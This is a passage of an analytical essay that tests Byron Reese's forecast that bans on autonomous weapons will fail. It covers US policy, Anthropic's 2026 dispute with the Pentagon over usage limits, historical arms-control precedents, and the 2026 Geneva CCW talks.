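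The political direction in 2026 supports Reese's view. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, notes that President Trump's 2025 National Security Strategy promises American dominance in autonomous weapons. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth followed with a memo on speeding up the military's use of AI. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut its efforts to test major weapons and assess the risk to civilians. These cuts may matter more than a change in the directive's wording would, because the directive relies on testing to protect people.

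### Anthropic's attempt to keep a limit in place

Reese imagines the army controlling the switch, but a supplier can also try to set limits. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, declined to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that the Pentagon rejected those limits on February 27. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against fully autonomous weapons, took the rejection as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards.

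Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, whose conditions included "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* calls the company's red lines thin, partly because there is no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. Anthropic's limit had the same problem. If a model draws up a list of targets and a drone then attacks them without further approval, the supplier and the army could easily disagree about whether the model directed the weapon.

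The courts have divided over the Pentagon's response. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

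The dispute supports Reese's point about motive, since the Pentagon fought hard to avoid a restriction on weapons it might want later. It doesn't show that the Pentagon has used Claude, or any other model, to attack people without human approval. The appeals court's reasoning is the more serious problem for suppliers. A company can enforce limits on its product only if it keeps some control after the sale, and the court accepted that this control can be grounds for treating the company as a risk.

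## Nuclear weapons, satellite navigation and the missile gap: can autonomous weapons be banned?

Customers asked for the approval step on the Korean turret, and Anthropic tried to set a limit in its dealings with the Pentagon. Neither choice binds anyone else, so campaigners want a limit in international law. Reese suspects that "attempts to ban these weapons will not work." He could mean that governments will never agree on a ban, or that they will agree on one and it will fail. Three of his four reasons are mainly reasons a ban would fail: the weapons are hard to define, the software is hard to contain and the hardware is cheap. The fourth, rivalry between countries, is also a reason governments might never agree to one.

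### The open letter and Hawking's article

In July 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of powerful technology, published the open letter that Reese mentions. More than a thousand researchers had already signed it, as Reese says, and thousands more people signed later. Reese says it urged a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but the signatories called for a slightly narrower "ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control." Many campaigners and governments want the law to require meaningful human control, which means that people must understand and direct each use of force. The letter excluded remotely piloted drones and cruise missiles whose targets people choose. The word "offensive" also seems to exclude guns like the Phalanx, which defend ships.

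The letter's signers warned mainly of an arms race. If one major power pressed ahead, the others would follow, and because the weapons need no rare materials, they would soon be cheap enough for terrorists and dictators to obtain. The signers agreed with Reese that the weapons would be cheap and hard to contain, but they saw this as a reason to act early, while he expects a ban to fail because of it.

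Reese also says that Stephen Hawking wrote an editorial in 2014 suggesting that these weapons might destroy the species through an AI arms race. This combines separate concerns. Hawking wrote the article for The Independent with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. It briefly mentions autonomous weapons as a near-term concern. It warns of a later catastrophe caused by machines that outthink people and that nobody can control, and the only arms race it mentions is a commercial one among technology companies. The fear of a military arms race comes from the 2015 letter, which doesn't predict extinction.

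### How much AI makes a weapon illegal

Reese thinks countries managed to contain nuclear weapons partly because they are straightforward. An explosion is either nuclear or it isn't, whereas robots with AI are "as gray as gray gets." Reese asks how much AI a weapon would need before it became illegal, since a land mine and the Terminator differ only in degree. In an AI Minute for Gigaom, Reese used only this reason to argue against a ban, not the other three.

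Even a nuclear explosion can be hard to identify. In September 1979 an American satellite designed to spot nuclear tests recorded a double flash over the ocean south of Africa. Many analysts believe it was a secret Israeli test, but a panel of scientists convened by the White House thought it probably wasn't a nuclear explosion, and the dispute continues.

Nuclear restraint also depends on much more than recognizing explosions. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promise not to build the bomb, and inspectors track their uranium and plutonium, which are difficult to produce. American protection gave allies such as Germany and Japan less reason to want bombs of their own. Nine countries have nuclear weapons despite these measures, but fear of retaliation has discouraged them from using them. Nuclear controls have gray areas too. Governments argued for decades about Iran's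 program because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or for a weapon.

The best answer to Reese's question is that a treaty can restrict autonomous weapons without measuring their AI. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed banning autonomous weapons that attack people, along with any whose effects nobody can adequately predict. Under its proposal, armies could use the rest within limits on targets, area and duration. The Korean turret would be illegal whenever it fired at people without human approval, however simple its software. The Harpy drone, which attacks radars, could remain legal.

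The Mine Ban Treaty already works this way, and so does the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. The convention covers toxic chemicals according to their purpose, so chlorine can legally be used to clean water but not to fill shells.

Checking compliance is much harder than writing the definition. An inspector can count missiles, but the turret looks the same in every mode, and its owner could change the setting after the inspector left. Mark Gubrud, the physicist whom Reese quotes on American policy, proposed a partial solution with Jürgen Altmann in 2013. Armies would keep a sealed record of each attack, showing who ordered it and what they saw, and would give an international body a digital fingerprint of the record. If someone later questioned the attack, the army would have to produce the record, and the fingerprint would reveal any tampering. The scheme might not expose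 an attack that an army had never recorded. Armies are also reluctant to show outsiders how they fight.

### What the limits on GPS do

Reese offers GPS as an example of successful containment. He says it "won't work" on anything moving faster than 1,200 miles per hour or flying above 60,000 feet, so that nobody can use it to guide missiles. His numbers are about right for many civilian receivers, whose traditional limits are 1,000 knots (about 1,150 miles per hour) and 18,000 meters (about 59,000 feet). These limits come from Western export controls and are enforced by the receivers, since the satellites only broadcast signals. Each receiver calculates its own position and speed, and a civilian one shuts off when it passes the limit. Military receivers have no such restriction.

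The limit is therefore usually set in software, an odd contrast to Reese's claim that software is "almost impossible to contain." Hobbyists have built receivers that ignore the limit, but it has lasted because relatively few companies make receiver chips in bulk, and they obey export rules.

The limits also do little about the weapons that matter here. They make it harder to guide a ballistic missile with a shop-bought receiver, but a cruise missile usually flies at about half the permitted speed, and the propeller-driven Shahed drones that Russia launches at Ukraine fly at little more than 100 miles per hour. GPS shows that governments can make an obvious misuse harder by regulating manufacturers, but that a narrow technical limit leaves plenty of other ways to build a weapon.

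Reese is right that governments can't recall software once it has spread. But a drone also needs motors, batteries and explosives, and an army that wants a hundred thousand drones needs factories, which are easier to regulate than software. Reese anticipates this objection, saying the hardware is "trivially inexpensive" next to large conventional weapons. This is true of small drones, but hardly of the Korean turret if Reese's price for it is right. Low cost makes it hard to keep a determined group from getting a few weapons, but it doesn't allow the group to mass-produce them unnoticed.

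Reese has terrorists in mind. He cites the report of a 2014 UN meeting as saying that they are seeking autonomous weapons and will probably get them. The report is the chair's summary of four days of informal talks between diplomats and invited experts, so it can show that people at the meeting were worried about terrorists, but it is poor evidence of what any terrorist group was doing. The worry was reasonable. Within a few years the Islamic State was dropping grenades from commercial drones in Iraq, although people were flying the drones.

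### The bomber gap and the missile gap

Reese expects several countries to feel they cannot risk going without AI weapons, and estimates that about two dozen countries are already developing them. He compares this to the Cold War, when the United States feared it was falling behind the Soviet Union in bombers and then in missiles. He thinks an "AI gap" would frighten defense planners even more.

The Cold War bomber and missile gaps were both imaginary. At an air show in 1955, the Soviet Union reportedly flew the same few bombers past the crowd more than once, and American analysts later predicted a fleet of hundreds. U-2 spy plane flights found no such fleet. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, American intelligence had used satellite photographs to estimate that the Soviet Union had only 10 to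 25 launchers, and the true number was even lower. The United States was ahead in both kinds of weapon. Reese doesn't claim the gaps were real and calls them "perceived or possible," but he dates the missile gap to the 1960s, although the fear belonged mostly to the late 1950s and was over by the end of 1961.

The comparison is more worrying because the gaps were false. A mistaken belief helped justify a very large American missile force, and mistakes about AI would be harder to correct, because satellite photographs can show missile silos but not what software a drone carries or whether that software works.

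The Cold War is also evidence against Reese, because the United States and the Soviet Union later agreed to limit their weapons. In 1972 they signed a treaty restricting missile defenses and an agreement freezing the number of missile launchers. They still distrusted each other, but each could count the other's silos from space. Fear of a rival therefore doesn't rule out a treaty, though this example best supports limits on things that can be counted, and human control of a weapon can't be counted.

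### Arguments for and against a treaty

Stuart Russell, who signed the open letter and wrote with Hawking, has made the best-known case for a treaty. His central point, like Scharre's about swarms, is that a few people could launch huge numbers of autonomous weapons. Russell therefore classes them as potential weapons of mass destruction, and says they could pick out victims by age, sex or ethnicity. In 2017 he helped make *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones kill politicians and students.

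Paul Scharre criticized the film in IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine. He thought that governments were unlikely to mass-produce such drones and let terrorists have them, that defenders would find countermeasures, and that a treaty wouldn't stop terrorists from building their own. Russell and three colleagues replied that a treaty would still stop arms companies from making the drones in huge numbers. They argued that terrorists building their own might manage dozens, but not the thousands needed for a catastrophic attack. This is a good answer to Reese's points about software and cost, since Russell and his colleagues accept that some weapons will escape any ban. It is less helpful if the danger comes from a large country that refuses to sign.

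The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argue against a ban in a 2013 paper subtitled *Why a Ban Won't Work and How the Laws of War Can*. They expect autonomy to arrive in small steps, with no obvious moment to forbid it. They also think a ban would restrain law-abiding countries while others cheated, and might prevent the development of weapons that spare civilians. They would rather governments apply the existing laws of war and build up shared standards gradually. Reese's reasoning is similar, but he only forecasts what will happen and doesn't recommend a policy. Anderson and Waxman's alternative also has a weakness, because it relies on armies to judge their own weapons, often in secret.

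Past bans give some support to both sides. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared, under international inspection, yet Syria went on using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013. A 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people has no inspectors, yet no army has made such lasers a regular weapon of war. That ban was easy to keep because armies have plenty of other ways to stop an enemy soldier, but autonomous weapons promise far greater advantages than blinding lasers did.

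Scharre takes a middle position. In *Army of None* (2018), he found that the success of past attempts to ban weapons depended largely on how horrific a weapon seemed, how useful it was and how many countries had to cooperate. He thinks a total ban on autonomous weapons is unlikely because they are useful and many countries would have to cooperate. He sees more hope for narrower rules, such as a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Armies would give up less under that ban, because they need a machine's speed mainly against missiles and aircraft. Another narrow rule would keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. The American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, endorsed that principle in November 2024, though not in a treaty.

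### The talks in Geneva

Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. Its five protocols set rules for particular weapons, including a ban on blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

In 2023 the members told a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. The Netherlands, which chaired the group, kept revising a draft called the "rolling text." In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that this draft was good enough to start negotiations. More than 70 countries held that view a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

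Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the members agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons on September 5, 2026. Reaching agreement meant losing some safeguards. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), relaying a Washington Post investigation, describes about 15 hours in which American and Russian diplomats cut provisions behind closed doors. They removed requirements that the weapons be "predictable" and "reliable," and that people verify targets identified by AI before a strike. The verification requirement was the closest the draft came to a universal approval step. The Post relied on documents and three unnamed sources, and neither government answered its questions.

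Support is much broader in the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, but its resolutions on autonomous weapons aren't binding. The first passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The latest received 163 votes in favor on October 29, 2026, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

Russia voted against the 2023 resolution and holds that existing law is enough. The United States has also long preferred existing law and voluntary standards. It supported the 2023 resolution but opposed the one in 2025. China abstained in 2023, and its position is less clear. It has said that it favors banning autonomous weapons, but in 2018 it described them as, among other things, impossible to switch off once started and able to learn beyond what people expect. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban based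 on this definition would hardly restrict China.

The members met again from November 16 for a review conference, held every five years or so to decide what the convention does next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol that year. Their proposal listed no specific prohibitions (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Peru's ambassador proposed a slower schedule ending in 2028. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked the delegates for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries in favor of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

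Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the draft changed on the final night. At about two in the morning on Saturday, November 21, it still said that countries would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions." Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned the prohibitions and restrictions that Guterres wanted. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. Its headline blames both Russia and the United States, but the last objections it describes are Russian.

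The members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years."

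### No ban agreed, or a ban that would not work

Eight years after Reese's book, no treaty bans autonomous weapons, and the two countries most responsible are the United States and Russia, the old rivals of the missile gap. To that extent, his forecast has held up well. But the difficulty of defining the weapons, the reason he stressed most, now looks less important than rivalry, because the members agreed on a weak text defining them and still failed to agree to negotiate.

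The consensus rule also helped prevent negotiations. A majority at the conference had backed them, and they would probably have begun under majority voting. Supporters can still leave Geneva and write a treaty among themselves, as the campaign against land mines did. They might get a ban that way, which would disprove the prediction that governments will never agree on one. But the countries most eager to build the weapons would probably stay out, just as none of the nine nuclear-armed countries has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

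No ban on autonomous weapons accepted by the major powers has been tried, so the result in Geneva is not evidence that one would fail. The nearest evidence, from chemical weapons and blinding lasers, suggests that a ban can make a weapon rarer without eliminating it. Whether such a ban succeeds depends on its aim. If armies stopped buying autonomous weapons by the hundred thousand but a few groups still built their own, Russell would have most of what he wants from a treaty, but Reese could still point out that the weapons existed.
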